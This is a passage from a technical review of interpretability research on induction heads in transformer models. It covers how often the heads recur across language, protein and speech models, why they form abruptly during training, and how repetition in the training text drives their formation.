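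None of these surveys includes a model with more than 13 billion parameters. Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku traced individual prompts and did not survey the model's heads. No comparable survey of a current commercial model seems to be public.

### Proteins, speech and DNA

Protein models provide the best evidence from outside language. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and many proteins contain the same stretch twice, sometimes with mutations in one copy. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied ESM-3 and ESM-C, transformers trained to fill in hidden amino acids from the chain on both sides. When the hidden amino acid lay in a repeated stretch, both models recovered it at least 99 per cent of the time if the copies were identical and about 79 per cent of the time if they differed.

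To find the components responsible, Pomerants and colleagues ran ESM-3 while feeding most of its components values from an altered sequence, in which the other copy of the repeat no longer gave the answer. They looked for a small set of untouched components that preserved at least 85 per cent of the model's performance. For repeats with mutations, 149 of the model's 1,152 attention heads consistently appeared in that set. Of these, 99 attend to positions a fixed distance away and 43 favour particular amino acids. The remaining seven are induction heads, which attend from one copy of the repeat to the matching position in the other.

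As in the textbook circuit, heads that read at fixed distances first gather information about the neighbourhood, and induction heads in the middle layers then use it to find the other copy. But these induction heads attend to the position that lines up with the hidden one, not to the position after a match, because the model fills a gap rather than continuing a sequence. They also work alongside neurons that respond to groups of chemically similar amino acids, which helps when the copies differ. This looks like a variant of the textbook circuit, adapted to another kind of prediction. It is also a strong case of recurrence, since the data, the training task and the direction of attention all differ from those in ordinary language models.

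Speech is a weaker case. Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models*, examined SpiritLM, which handles both written text and speech cut into short sound units. They ranked its heads by prefix matching, separately for text and speech tokens. Half of the top 50 heads for speech were also in the top 50 for text. Removing the top 50 speech heads, or only the 25 not shared with the text list, sharply reduced the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt that it should read a sentence aloud. Removing 50 random heads reduced that ability only slightly.

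The heads clearly matter in speech, but SpiritLM began as Meta's text model Llama-2-7B and learned speech through further training, so at least some of its induction heads probably formed before it learned speech. Llama-2 scores higher than SpiritLM on repeated text, and Pouw and colleagues suggest that training on speech weakened the heads, though they note that this still needs to be checked.

For DNA models, there is evidence of in-context learning but not of induction heads. Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, gave the DNA model Evo2 abstract patterns written in the four letters of the genetic code. Its performance rose roughly in step with the logarithm of the number of examples, as it does in language models. Induction heads could produce such a curve, but so could other mechanisms, so this result can't be counted as another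 case of induction heads. Nobody seems to have looked for induction heads in models that generate images or music.

### Five ways two circuits can correspond

Saying that GPT-2 and a protein model contain the "same" circuit doesn't specify what has to match. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, follows neuroscientists, who match cell types across animals by several separate criteria. Two circuits can correspond in function (their parts do the same thing), development (they form at similar points in training), position (they occupy similar layers), relation (their parts connect to other parts in the same way) and configuration (they occupy similar regions of the space of possible weights). Trott treats function as the minimum for calling two circuits the same and the others as further evidence.

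Trott judges that induction heads correspond across models in function, development, relation to other heads and, roughly, position. The correspondence in relation follows from Trott's definition, which makes an induction head part of a circuit with a previous-token head. Most surveys instead define induction heads by their behaviour, which does not require such a circuit, so the connection has to be checked in each model.

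Trott tested development and position on previous-token heads, the other half of the circuit. For four of the smaller Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, there are nine versions trained from different random seeds, and Trott used all 36 of these models. At 16 points in training, each model read English stories, and Trott computed for every head the average attention from a token to the one before it:

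R = (1/(n − 1)) Σ A_(i, i−1), with i running from 2 to n,

where n is the number of tokens in the sentence.

Strong previous-token attention emerged in models of all four sizes after roughly a thousand training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. A curve predicting a model's highest score from the training step alone accounted for 95 per cent of the variation across all models. The trajectories of two models had an average correlation of 0.99 when the models were the same size and 0.95 when they were different sizes. The scores of larger models began to rise slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached higher values.

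The heads' positions were much less regular. In the 14-million-parameter model, the heads formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others, and across sizes they tended only loosely towards the middle layers. As Trott notes, a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect it to match. The study measured attention but did not test what the heads do for the model. It is therefore evidence that a pattern of attention develops similarly across models, but it does not show whether induction heads follow from that pattern on the same schedule.

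### The same starting weights, different heads

The strongest evidence on position comes from an experiment on what a model keeps from one round of training to the next. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) trained small language models in two stages. In the first, each model learned from English, German or Turkish text, from English with every word replaced by its part of speech, or from Shuffle-Dyck, an artificial language of brackets in which every bracket must close but pairs of different types may cross. They then discarded the tokenizer, embeddings and output matrix, removing everything tied to particular tokens, and trained the rest of the model on English with new versions of those parts. Each model had 127 million parameters, 12 layers and 144 heads in total.

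To see where heads form, they trained each body three times, changing the embeddings, tokenizer and data order each time. The bodies came from the first stage, except for a random one that had skipped it. The overlap in the table is the number of heads found in both runs of a pair divided by the number found in either, averaged over pairs.

| Starting body | Previous-token heads in all three runs / in any run | Overlap | Induction heads in all three runs / in any run | Overlap |
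|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 / 10 | 0.14 | 0 / 12 | 0.00 |
| Shuffle-Dyck | 1 / 8 | 0.34 | 0 / 19 | 0.03 |
| Parts of speech | 3 / 6 | 0.63 | 4 / 5 | 0.87 |
| English | 2 / 6 | 0.44 | 3 / 4 | 0.83 |

The three runs in the first row began with identical random attention weights, but no induction head formed in the same place in any two runs. The architecture and the body's random starting weights therefore do not determine which heads become induction heads. When the body had first been trained on English or on parts of speech, induction heads formed in nearly the same places in each run, and the ones common to all three runs were exactly those that had formed in the first stage. A first stage on Shuffle-Dyck produced no induction heads, and those that formed later were in different places from run to run.

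The inherited circuit also accounted for most of the benefit of the first stage. Fittschen and colleagues measured this benefit by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, where lower is better. After 10 million words of second-stage training, the best English body had 45 per cent lower perplexity than a fresh model. The reduction was 35 per cent for German, 37 for Turkish, 20 for parts of speech and 11 for Shuffle-Dyck. In a longer run, most of the English advantage disappeared between about 15 and 30 million words, just as the fresh model formed its own induction heads. By 300 million words the English advantage was within the noise, and Shuffle-Dyck was slightly ahead.

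A transplant experiment tested the connection. Copying the first layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads from a body trained on English into an otherwise random model recovered 79 per cent of the gain measured after 30 million words. Copying the first layer with six random heads recovered 37 per cent. Replacing the circuit in the English body with random weights left only 6 per cent of the gain. The six circuit heads without the first layer recovered 15 per cent, so previous-token and induction heads were far from sufficient on their own.

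The first layer matters because of how a previous-token head finds its target. These models use the rotary method for position, which turns pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. If a head's query and key are otherwise the same everywhere, its score depends only on the distance Δ between two positions:

score(Δ) = Σ_p A_p cos(θ_p Δ − φ_p),

where pair p turns by θ_p per position, and A_p and φ_p depend on the head's weights. Setting φ_p = θ_p turns each term into A_p cos(θ_p(Δ − 1)), which peaks at a distance of one. In the English body, the fastest-turning pairs did this, while the slow pairs lowered the score of all positions by about the same amount and so suppressed the more distant ones. The constant that the queries and keys need came from the MLP in the first layer. Removing that MLP's output cut one head's previous-token score from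 0.99 to 0.03, and putting back only its average restored it.

Fittschen and colleagues wrote a circuit of this kind into a random model by hand, using measurements of the English body but none of its weights. The model's induction heads scored 0.74 to 0.81 before any training. After 30 million words, the model reached a perplexity of 70.5, compared with 70.9 for the English body and 88.4 for a fresh model. The benefit therefore came from the computation rather than from knowledge of English in the transplanted weights. The experiments cover one small architecture with three seeds, and the detailed analysis covers one English body, so larger models may build the circuit differently.

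### Heads that descend from other heads

Biologists distinguish between features that two species inherited from a common ancestor and features that each evolved separately. Only separate origins show that a design tends to arise again. The same distinction applies to induction heads, because developers often start a model from parts of an older one.

Sometimes heads are copied within a single model. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) studied models that start shallow and grow by duplicating blocks of layers, with the copies then training independently. Their main example grew from 4 layers to 36, at the 3-billion-parameter scale. They took the twelve heads with the highest prefix-matching scores at the end of training and traced each back through the duplications.

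The twelve heads came from only four in the original shallow model. Ten descended from two heads that already scored highly before the first duplication. The other two came from heads that scored poorly at first and developed the behaviour later. In the finished network, strong heads recur every four layers, which is the size of the duplicated block. A model trained at full depth from the start shows no such repetition.

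This parallels the yeast bi-fans that sit inside a few large arrays, and networks that acquire common patterns by copying their own parts. It would therefore be a mistake to count twelve heads as twelve separate discoveries of the design. The copies do affect what the model can do, however. When Kapl and colleagues disabled a large enough share of the heads with high induction scores, the grown model lost more of its ability to learn from examples than the conventional one did. Duplication explains where these heads came from, but it leaves open whether later training kept them because they were useful.

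A fair count of recurrence would therefore count each training run that began from random weights once. By that standard, all the heads in a grown model together count as one case, and SpiritLM adds little to the evidence from Llama-2. The three runs from Fittschen and colleagues' English body also share one origin, so their agreement in the table is weaker evidence than it looks. Their three runs from a random body count for more because the heads ended up in different places. Runs that share data but not starting weights, like the Pythia seeds, show that the result holds with different starting weights, but they don't test whether it holds with different training data.

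Plenty of evidence remains after this discount. Different developers trained Olsson and colleagues' models, GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and the protein models on different data. Induction heads would be hard to dismiss as an accident of one training run even if far fewer models had separate origins.

### How far the wiring recurs

Function is the best supported of Trott's five correspondences. The characteristic attention pattern occurs in nearly every multi-layer transformer where researchers have looked for it, and removing the heads from several of these models impairs copying or learning from the prompt. Development is the next best supported, with good evidence for previous-token heads in one model family. Position is at best a loose tendency, and Fittschen and colleagues' random body shows that it does little to constrain individual heads.

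There is almost no evidence on whether configuration recurs. Fittschen and colleagues found the same statistical pattern in the first-layer MLPs of other seeds and other trained bodies, which suggests that they may produce the constant in the same way. But their hand-built circuit worked as well as the learned one without copying its weights, so a circuit can do the job without closely matching the learned weights.

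The connection between heads matters most for the wiring, and the evidence for it is good but covers few models. In two-layer attention-only models, Elhage and colleagues and the Redwood researchers traced the induction head's keys to a previous-token head. In Fittschen and colleagues' 12-layer English body, removing both previous-token heads cut one induction head's score from 0.70 to 0.01, as expected from the standard circuit. The protein models have a similar division of labour between heads. Most other surveys do not report on the connection. S and colleagues found previous-token heads in earlier layers, which is compatible with the standard wiring but does not show that the later heads read from them.

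In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues' evidence points to a second circuit behind the same scores, so similar scores may not mean the same wiring. The evidence supports the claim that the behaviour recurs widely, but evidence that the wiring recurs comes from only a handful of mostly small models. Repeating Fittschen and colleagues' removal test on models from many families would show how widely the wiring recurs.

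## Why induction heads form abruptly in training

Most surveys of induction heads score networks that have finished training, but the selection reading of function also requires evidence of how the heads formed. The best-known fact about their formation is that it is sudden.

### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues saved copies of their models throughout training and measured in-context learning as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. This gap was below 0.15 nats (units of loss computed with the natural logarithm) until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. By about 5 billion tokens it had reached roughly 0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of training in models of very different sizes. On a geometric average, a gap of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times (e^0.4) as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, compared with 1.16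 times for a gap of 0.15.

Induction heads appeared in the same window, and the training loss showed a small bump. A loss curve normally flattens as training goes on, and only here did it steepen again. In large models the bump came 1 or 2 per cent of the way through training. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

Olsson and colleagues called this a phase change, by analogy with melting ice. The bump is small, but the curve averages over many thousands of tokens, so even learning a skill such as arithmetic would hardly show on it. They compared the model's predictions for the opening of *Harry Potter* before and after the change. The model became much better at completing later appearances of "Dursley", but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A copying rule would produce both effects.

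No scheduled change in the training settings coincided with the window, and small models trained on a different dataset went through the same change. More than three quarters of the final in-context learning appeared during the window, but Olsson and colleagues gave several reasons for caution about crediting induction heads with that share. They had only about 15 snapshots for the large models, so two separate changes could look simultaneous. Induction heads and the improvement in in-context learning might also share a cause. Perhaps this is when a network first learns to use one layer's output in another, which would make induction heads possible along with many other mechanisms. Finally, the mechanism behind in-context learning may change later in training, even though the gap between predictions at the 50th and 500th tokens stays at 0.4. Predictions at the 50th token keep improving after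 the phase change, so those at the 500th must improve equally to maintain the gap, and other components may be responsible for that.

The common-cause objection is weaker for the smallest models. Olsson and colleagues tried an altered architecture in which a head can mix the preceding token's key into the current token's key, which lets a single layer perform induction. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning even though they have no second layer to learn to use.

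Observing that two things happen together doesn't explain why they happen suddenly, and neither does removing heads from a finished model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that removing a head shows that the finished model needs it, but doesn't show that the circuit's formation produced the ability. To study formation, researchers have to intervene while the network is learning.

### Parts that work only in combination

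Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, did this with two-layer attention-only transformers that had eight heads in the second layer. Each training sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The network had to give that character's label. The researchers reassigned the labels at random in every sequence, so the network had to read them from the context rather than memorise them.

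At first the loss fell to ln 2, about 0.69, and stayed there for a long time. The network had learned to choose one of the two labels in the context, but not how to tell which was correct, so it was right half the time. Then the loss dropped almost to zero, accuracy rose to 99.99 per cent, and second-layer heads began to attend to the correct label. The trained network also handled characters it had never seen.

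The researchers then repeated the training while supplying parts of the computation so the model didn't have to learn them, a technique they call clamping. For instance, they could make a first-layer head attend to the previous token throughout training while everything else learned as usual. To keep the circuit simple, they left active only the second-layer head that had become strongest in the original run.

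| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token operation | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | The previous-token operation and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
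| The previous-token operation and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth |
| The previous-token operation and matching | Copying | Smooth |

The plateau disappeared or nearly disappeared only when a single part was left to learn. Singh and colleagues conclude that the circuit has three interacting parts: the previous-token operation, matching and copying. Earlier work focused on finding the right label and tended to assume that copying it was easy.

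A toy model shows why such parts produce a plateau. Singh and colleagues use three vectors that multiply together, but single numbers are enough for the idea. Let a, b and c be the strengths of the three parts, each with a correct value of 1, and let the loss be

L = ½(1 − abc)².

Gradient descent then changes a at the rate

da/dt = bc(1 − abc),

and b and c change in the same way. While b and c are tiny, improving a barely lowers the loss, so a hardly grows, and the same is true of the other two. As each one grows, it increases the rate at which the others grow. Starting any unlearned number at 0.01 and fixing the others at 1 gives these times for the product to reach one half:

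| Numbers left to learn | Time until abc = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| One | 0.7 |
| Two | 4.6 |
| Three | 99 |

With three numbers to learn, their product is still below 0.01 at time 95. The loss stays nearly flat for almost all of the time it takes to learn them, then drops quickly, even though nothing outside the system has changed. If all three numbers start at exactly zero, they never move.

The division into parts also helps to explain why the phase change can be delayed. When Singh and colleagues increased the number of character classes, the change came later because matching took longer to learn, while copying did not. With more labels, copying took longer instead. They suggest that a language model with a larger vocabulary might therefore form induction heads later. The experiment used one small task, and the toy model is only an analogy for the network. But the clamping results would be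 hard to explain if each part reduced the loss independently.

### More heads than the task needs

All eight second-layer heads developed some induction behaviour, although the task needs fewer. Removing the strongest head lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and removing any other single head had almost no effect. Keeping only the strongest head gave about 98 per cent accuracy, as did keeping only the other seven. The heads' contributions add up, so removing one head at a time can make each look unnecessary. This may have happened in Saldaña Ulloa's tests of GPT-2 models.

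Singh and colleagues next trained networks with only one second-layer head active throughout. Whichever head they chose eventually learned the task almost perfectly, though later than the full set did, so the extra heads speed up learning but aren't necessary for the final result.

The first layer had the same redundancy. Three of its heads attended to the previous token, and each alone was enough for at least one of the strongest induction heads to reach above-chance accuracy. Several previous-token heads therefore connected to several induction heads, not in separate pairs.

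These results affect how to count a motif, because the need to copy can explain why the network has an induction circuit but not how many induction heads it has. Heads form as long as forming them lowers the loss, and during training this produces more heads than the final network needs. On the selection reading, the extra heads can still have copying as their function, because a head's function depends on why it formed, even if the network could now do without it.

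### Three directions out of nineteen

Clamping identifies the parts but does not predict how long they take to form. To predict that, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues simplified the network until they could prove results about its training (*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, 2025). In their task, the model receives N pairs of items and labels, then must give the label of one of the items. The model has two attention layers with one head each, and a final linear layer. Each attention layer places its output next to its input instead of adding the two, so different kinds of information never mix.

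If every vector has D numbers, this model has 28D² weights, or 280,000 when D is 100. Muşat and colleagues proved that training nevertheless stays within a space of 19 dimensions, whatever the size of D. The proof uses symmetry. Rotating all the item vectors together leaves the overall distribution of the data unchanged, so the average gradient must also be unchanged. That rules out nearly every pattern of weights, leaving 19 multipliers that each scale a fixed, simple block of the weight matrices.

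The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that each step uses the gradient averaged over all possible data, and that the data have no preferred direction. With ordinary training on samples, the final weights still had the predicted structure.

Only three of the 19 multipliers grew large: α makes each label attend to the item before it, β makes the final item attend to the label whose recorded item matches, and γ sends the attended label to the output. Together they form an induction circuit, and they correspond closely to the three parts that Singh and colleagues found. When Muşat and colleagues held the other 16 at zero, the circuit formed slightly sooner.

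The three multipliers emerge in a fixed order: γ, then β, then α.

Before training, attention is spread evenly, so the second layer returns an average of everything in the context. The correct label makes up roughly 1/N of that average, so sending the average to the output is slightly useful. γ therefore grows first, after a time proportional to N. Next, β can begin to grow because even an untrained first layer retrieves a little of each item at the label that follows it. That signal is diluted by a further factor of N, so the wait is proportional to N². Once the network can match and output labels, sharpening the first layer's attention helps much more, and α follows quickly.

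The model therefore learns the parts in the opposite order to how the finished circuit uses them. The total wait also grows as N², so for large N, doubling the number of pairs roughly quadruples it. This part of the proof needs stronger assumptions, including that only the three multipliers can change, that the input vectors are at right angles to each other, and that the question always concerns the last pair. The wait also grew quadratically in simulations.

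The order may not be the same in language models. In ordinary text, the last two tokens together predict the next one better than the last token alone, so information about the previous token is useful even without induction. Training a language model could therefore favor forming previous-token heads before any induction head uses their output.

### When the change comes in a language model

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for a rule that holds for ordinary text. They varied the batch size B, which is the number of text sequences the network processes before each update of its weights, and the context size C, which is the number of tokens in each sequence. For every model they tracked the highest prefix-matching score of any head and took the onset to be the point where that score starts to climb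 steeply. Using 35 models with between 50 million and 6.9 billion parameters, they found that the number of training tokens at onset is approximately

N = T B^0.63 C^0.38, with T = e^13.26, or about 574,000.

The table works this out for a small training run and for the settings of the Pythia models.

| | B = 16, C = 1,024 | B = 1,024, C = 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| B^0.63 | 5.74 | 78.8 |
| C^0.38 | 13.9 | 18.1 |
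| Tokens at onset | 46 million | 0.82 billion |
| Tokens per update | 16,384 | 2,097,152 |
| Updates at onset | about 2,800 | about 390 |

The second run needs 18 times as many tokens but only a seventh as many updates. Larger batches therefore reduce the number of updates needed, but less than proportionally. Doubling the batch size reduces the updates needed by about 23 per cent and increases the tokens needed by about 55 per cent.

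Model size made no measurable difference. When Aoyama and colleagues included it in the regression, its coefficient was −0.003 (p = 0.97). This fits an explanation in which the circuit's parts reinforce each other during learning, rather than one in which a model must be large enough to hold the circuit. However, the test is narrower than the range of sizes suggests, because every model above 350 million parameters came from the Pythia family and had the same batch and context sizes.

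The correlation between predicted and observed token counts was 0.986. In a harder test, Aoyama and colleagues fitted the rule to four fifths of the models and predicted the onset, measured in updates, for the rest. The rule accounted for 77 to 93 per cent of the variation. The exponents are not certain to two decimal places. A fit to six settings, repeated with three random seeds, gave averages equivalent to B^0.53 and C^0.41.

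The predicted onset also depends on how onset is defined. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports that induction appears in Pythia 1B at about 6 billion tokens, far later than the predicted 0.82 billion. That study used only ten widely spaced checkpoints, while Aoyama and colleagues marked the beginning of the rise. Neither figure is universal, and the 2.5 to 5 billion tokens that Olsson and colleagues observed apply to their own training settings.

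An early onset is also not an advantage in itself. In runs with a fixed amount of text and a context of 1,024 tokens, larger batches moved the onset earlier, but the final loss improved only up to a batch size of 64 and then got worse.

### Why longer contexts both hasten and delay

The rule appears to contradict the proof by Muşat and colleagues. Under the rule, doubling the context size cuts the number of updates before onset by about a third, whereas in the proof, doubling the number of pairs quadruples the training time before onset. Units explain part of the confusion, since a longer context in the language models means fewer updates but *more* tokens. But training time in the proof corresponds to updates, so a real difference remains.

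Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, also found that longer contexts cause delay. They trained small transformers, with MLPs, on a similar task of recalling the partner of a given token. The length of the plateau was proportional to

V^0.79 P^2.25,

where V is the number of different tokens and P is the number of pairs in the context. Doubling the pairs made the plateau nearly five times as long. They suggest that the exponent for P is so high because two attention layers must each learn to pick out a single token, and each depends on the other. The two layers learned at the same time, with a single drop in the loss.

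Adding text has a different effect in the recall tasks than in language modelling. Each recall sequence contains one question, and extra pairs only add wrong answers to search through. A language model predicts every token, so a longer context gives it more predictions to learn from at each update. Longer natural text also contains more repeated pairs of tokens. In the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, roughly 1 per cent of tokens complete a pair that has already occurred in a 64-token context, and roughly 6 per cent do in a 1,024-token context.

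Repetition can offset length even in a recall task. When Zucchet and colleagues repeated the relevant token several times in the context, the network learned up to four times faster. In the simplest model they analysed, where attention has to find one relevant token among T, the plateau's duration is proportional to T divided by the number of times that token appears. Doubling both the length of the text and the number of times the token appears would therefore leave the plateau unchanged.

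Aoyama and colleagues accept this reconciliation and infer from it that their rule may hold only until the difficulty of searching outweighs the benefits of more predictions and more repeats. Those benefits should eventually level off, while the search keeps getting harder. In some of their runs, the largest contexts did seem to delay the onset, though they regard the explanation as plausible but unproven.

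### Steady data, sudden heads

The jump might also occur because the model happens to be trained on some especially instructive text at that moment. This explanation could not be ruled out for most of Olsson and colleagues' models, because those models shared training data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* tests it in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. The method estimates how much each training example raises a particular head's induction score by comparing the direction in which the example pushes the head's weights with the direction that would raise the score.

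The top 10 per cent of examples accounted for up to half of the total influence. Many of these were highly repetitive, including XML, LaTeX, program code, database rows and a meaningless string repeated over and over. The heads formed later or more weakly when the researchers retrained models without the most influential examples, never more than 10 per cent of the data, and sooner when they duplicated those examples. Removing or duplicating random examples had little effect. Models in both conditions eventually reached similar scores, so the examples affected the timing much more than the outcome.

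The influential examples were spread evenly over the stretch of training that the researchers analysed, with no cluster just before the jump. The researchers then replaced the influential examples from steps 1,400 to 1,500, when the heads were emerging, with influential examples from earlier or later. The replacements also worked, and better than random ones. This is stronger evidence than the even spread, because influence scores are only estimates. Induction scores kept rising even when the researchers blocked learning from 95 per cent of the examples in that window.

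The paper concludes that induction heads form by steady accumulation, with a sudden change once training passes a critical number of tokens. Steady accumulation agrees well with the toy model, where a constant push produces slow growth and then fast growth. The critical number is doubtful. The toy model needs no threshold, and under the rule for language models, the number of tokens at onset can differ 18-fold between training settings, so a fixed amount of data cannot trigger the change.

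Artificial repetitive text also sped up the formation of induction heads. The researchers used a language model to describe the patterns in the most influential examples and to write programs that generate similar text. Adding this text raised induction scores at the end of the training interval by 10 to 16 per cent in all four model sizes. Examples based on the 14-million-parameter model helped the 160-million-parameter model more than examples based on the larger model itself. Models of different sizes seem to learn the circuit from the same kind of structure, and the meaning of the text seems to matter little.

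### What abruptness adds to the case for a motif

Some of the abruptness can come from how copying is measured. Aoyama and colleagues tracked how often a model's top prediction was the token that a copying rule would give. This measure shows no improvement when the correct token rises from last place among 50,257 to second. With a batch size of 512, the model appeared never to learn to copy by this measure, although the correct token's average rank had improved sharply. But attention scores and average ranks also changed abruptly, so the phase change is not just an artefact of counting correct answers.

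Even a genuine jump, visible on the loss curve, is weak evidence that a part exists because of what it does. The equation for a, b and c isn't specific to copying, and any computation whose parts multiply together could appear in the same way. Zucchet and colleagues note that much simpler networks without attention also learn in sudden steps. A spandrel, or by-product, could arrive just as suddenly if it came along with a circuit that forms this way.

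The cause of the jump is more informative than the jump itself. In the small networks, the previous-token part grows because the matching and copying parts make its output useful, and they grow because of it in turn. This comes close to meeting Wright's definition, since the effect of the whole circuit helps to explain why each part is there. But Singh, Muşat and their colleagues built the need to copy into their tasks, which a network can solve only by reading the answer from the context. Their results therefore show how such a need can produce the circuit, but not whether ordinary text creates that need. The experiments with repetitive examples come closer to answering that, because they changed the training data of real language models.

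*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* tracks three open models, Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, through training and identifies induction heads afresh at each checkpoint. Most of the heads that qualify at the end already do so within about the first 1 per cent of training. Many others, including some of the dominant ones, qualify for a time and then lose the pattern, yet the model can still perform induction. One would expect the ability to outlast these heads if continued training kept rewarding it and several heads could supply it. There would be no particular reason to expect this if the heads were merely left over from a sudden early event.

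## Whether the need to copy explains why the heads are there

If induction heads form because language models need to copy, changing that need should change the heads. Researchers can change the need by varying how much the training text repeats. They can also keep the text the same and either change which predictions count towards the loss or give the model another way to copy.

### How often copying would help

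Ordinary text is very repetitive. *Copy-Paste Language Models* reports that about 60 per cent of tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a large training collection of educational web pages, occur earlier in their 4,000-token context. An induction head would help predict far fewer of them, because a word often returns after a word it has not followed before. A stricter count includes only tokens that complete a pair of adjacent tokens seen earlier in the context. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) found that 31.7 per cent of tokens met this condition in its training data, from a mixed collection called the Pile.

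Aoyama and colleagues split the stricter count into two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context. Reliability is the share of these repeats that are followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. B follows A both times and F follows E both times, but the second B is followed by E instead of C, and nothing follows the last F. The reliability is therefore 2/4, or 0.5. Multiplying the two gives the share of tokens that complete an earlier pair.

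The table gives averages for four text collections, split into tokens as GPT-2 would split them.

| Text | Context length | Frequency | Reliability | Tokens completing an earlier pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-100 (web pages) | 64 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 1% |
| CC-100 | 1,024 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 6% |
| FineWeb (web pages) | 1,024 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 16% |
| Dolma (mixed sources) | 1,024 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 16% |
| The Pile (mixed sources) | 1,024 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 36% |

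The need to copy therefore varies widely with the text and the length of the context. It also depends on the tokenizer, since one with a smaller vocabulary breaks words into more pieces, which creates more repeats. With Llama 3's larger vocabulary and a context of 2,048 tokens, the share for the Pile is about 33 per cent, close to Şahin and colleagues' count.

Trott sees a clear link between what induction heads do and what training asks of a model, because keeping track of earlier token sequences is an intuitive way to predict the next token. A short calculation turns that link into predictions that experiments can test. Suppose a head already attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence, call it c, and adds an amount s to its logit. If the next token turns out to be x, then

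d ln p(x)/ds = 1 − p(c) if x is c, and −p(c) if it is not.

Gradient descent therefore strengthens the head when copying gives the right answer and weakens it when copying gives the wrong one. If p(c) is about the same at every repeat, the average push per token is

f (r − p(c)),

where f is the frequency and r the reliability. The head grows until the model gives the copied token a probability of r. In this simplified picture, the head grows because of its effect on the loss, as the selection reading requires. More frequent or more reliable repeats should produce stronger heads. The push should disappear if copying never gives the right answer, or if another part of the network has already raised p(c) to r.

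### Text that repeats more or less

When Aoyama and colleagues trained models on CC-100 with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, no induction heads formed. More than 95 per cent of these sequences contain no repeated pair of tokens. But shortening the context also reduces the number of tokens in each update, so the researchers then kept the context at 64 tokens and varied the proportion of sequences with a repeated pair. Prefix-matching scores were higher when more sequences contained a repeat, but there was no measurable change in when the scores began to rise. When only 30 per cent of sequences contained a repeat, no induction heads formed.

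For finer control, they generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of CC-100 and imposed a chosen frequency and reliability on the second half of each 64-token sequence. They trained 60 two-layer models, one for each combination of ten frequencies between 0.01 and 0.9 and six reliabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. No induction heads formed at a reliability of 0.1, even when the frequency was 0.9. When the frequency was 0.1, the heads formed at every reliability above 0.2.

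The researchers fitted a curve to the highest prefix-matching score in each model. The predicted score is one half along the boundary

P_B = 0.156 × P_A^(−0.378),

where P_A is the frequency and P_B the reliability. When one token in ten is a repeat, the boundary lies at a reliability of about 0.37. When only one in a hundred is a repeat, it lies at about 0.89. Weaker heads can form somewhat below the line, as they did at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3.

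In the fitted curve, the score is more than twice as sensitive to reliability as to frequency. Induction heads formed at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not when the two values were swapped, although both combinations give the same number of repeated pairs. The formula for the push suggests why. Both combinations push the head about equally hard at first, but with a reliability of 0.1 the push ends once the copied token has a probability of 0.1. If that probability starts at 0.01, perfect use of the repeats reduces the loss by 0.13 nats per token at the low reliability and 0.38 at the high one. The size of this reduction cannot be the whole explanation. If induction heads formed whenever it passed a fixed minimum, it would be the same everywhere on the boundary, but on the same assumption it is about 0.04 nats at a frequency of 0.01 and about 0.11 at a frequency of 0.1.

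The boundary also fails for natural text. Models trained on CC-100 in 64-token contexts formed induction heads, although the text's reliability is 0.07 and the boundary at its frequency is 0.30. A likely reason is that repetition in natural text is uneven, whereas the artificial text applied one rate to every token. Names recur much more reliably than common words, and some passages are far more repetitive than others. Reliability in these short CC-100 sequences has a standard deviation of 0.09, larger than its average. A minority of very repetitive passages could create most of the pressure to form induction heads, much as a tenth of the examples accounted for up to half of the influence in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*.

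Repetition alone was not enough to produce induction heads either. Aoyama and colleagues built nine artificial languages, and in three of them each word was chosen independently of the word before it, apart from the imposed repeats. Models trained on those three never developed high prefix-matching scores, even when the frequency and reliability of the repeats were both 0.9. The models did learn to copy according to other measures, including how much individual heads raised the logit of the correct token. The researchers cannot explain the mismatch but suggest that the models may copy by a different mechanism.

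Near the boundary, other properties of the text mattered too. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed in only one of the nine languages. In that language, words depended on their neighbours and fell into categories, and a few words were very common while most were rare, as in real languages.

### Changing how much each repeat counts

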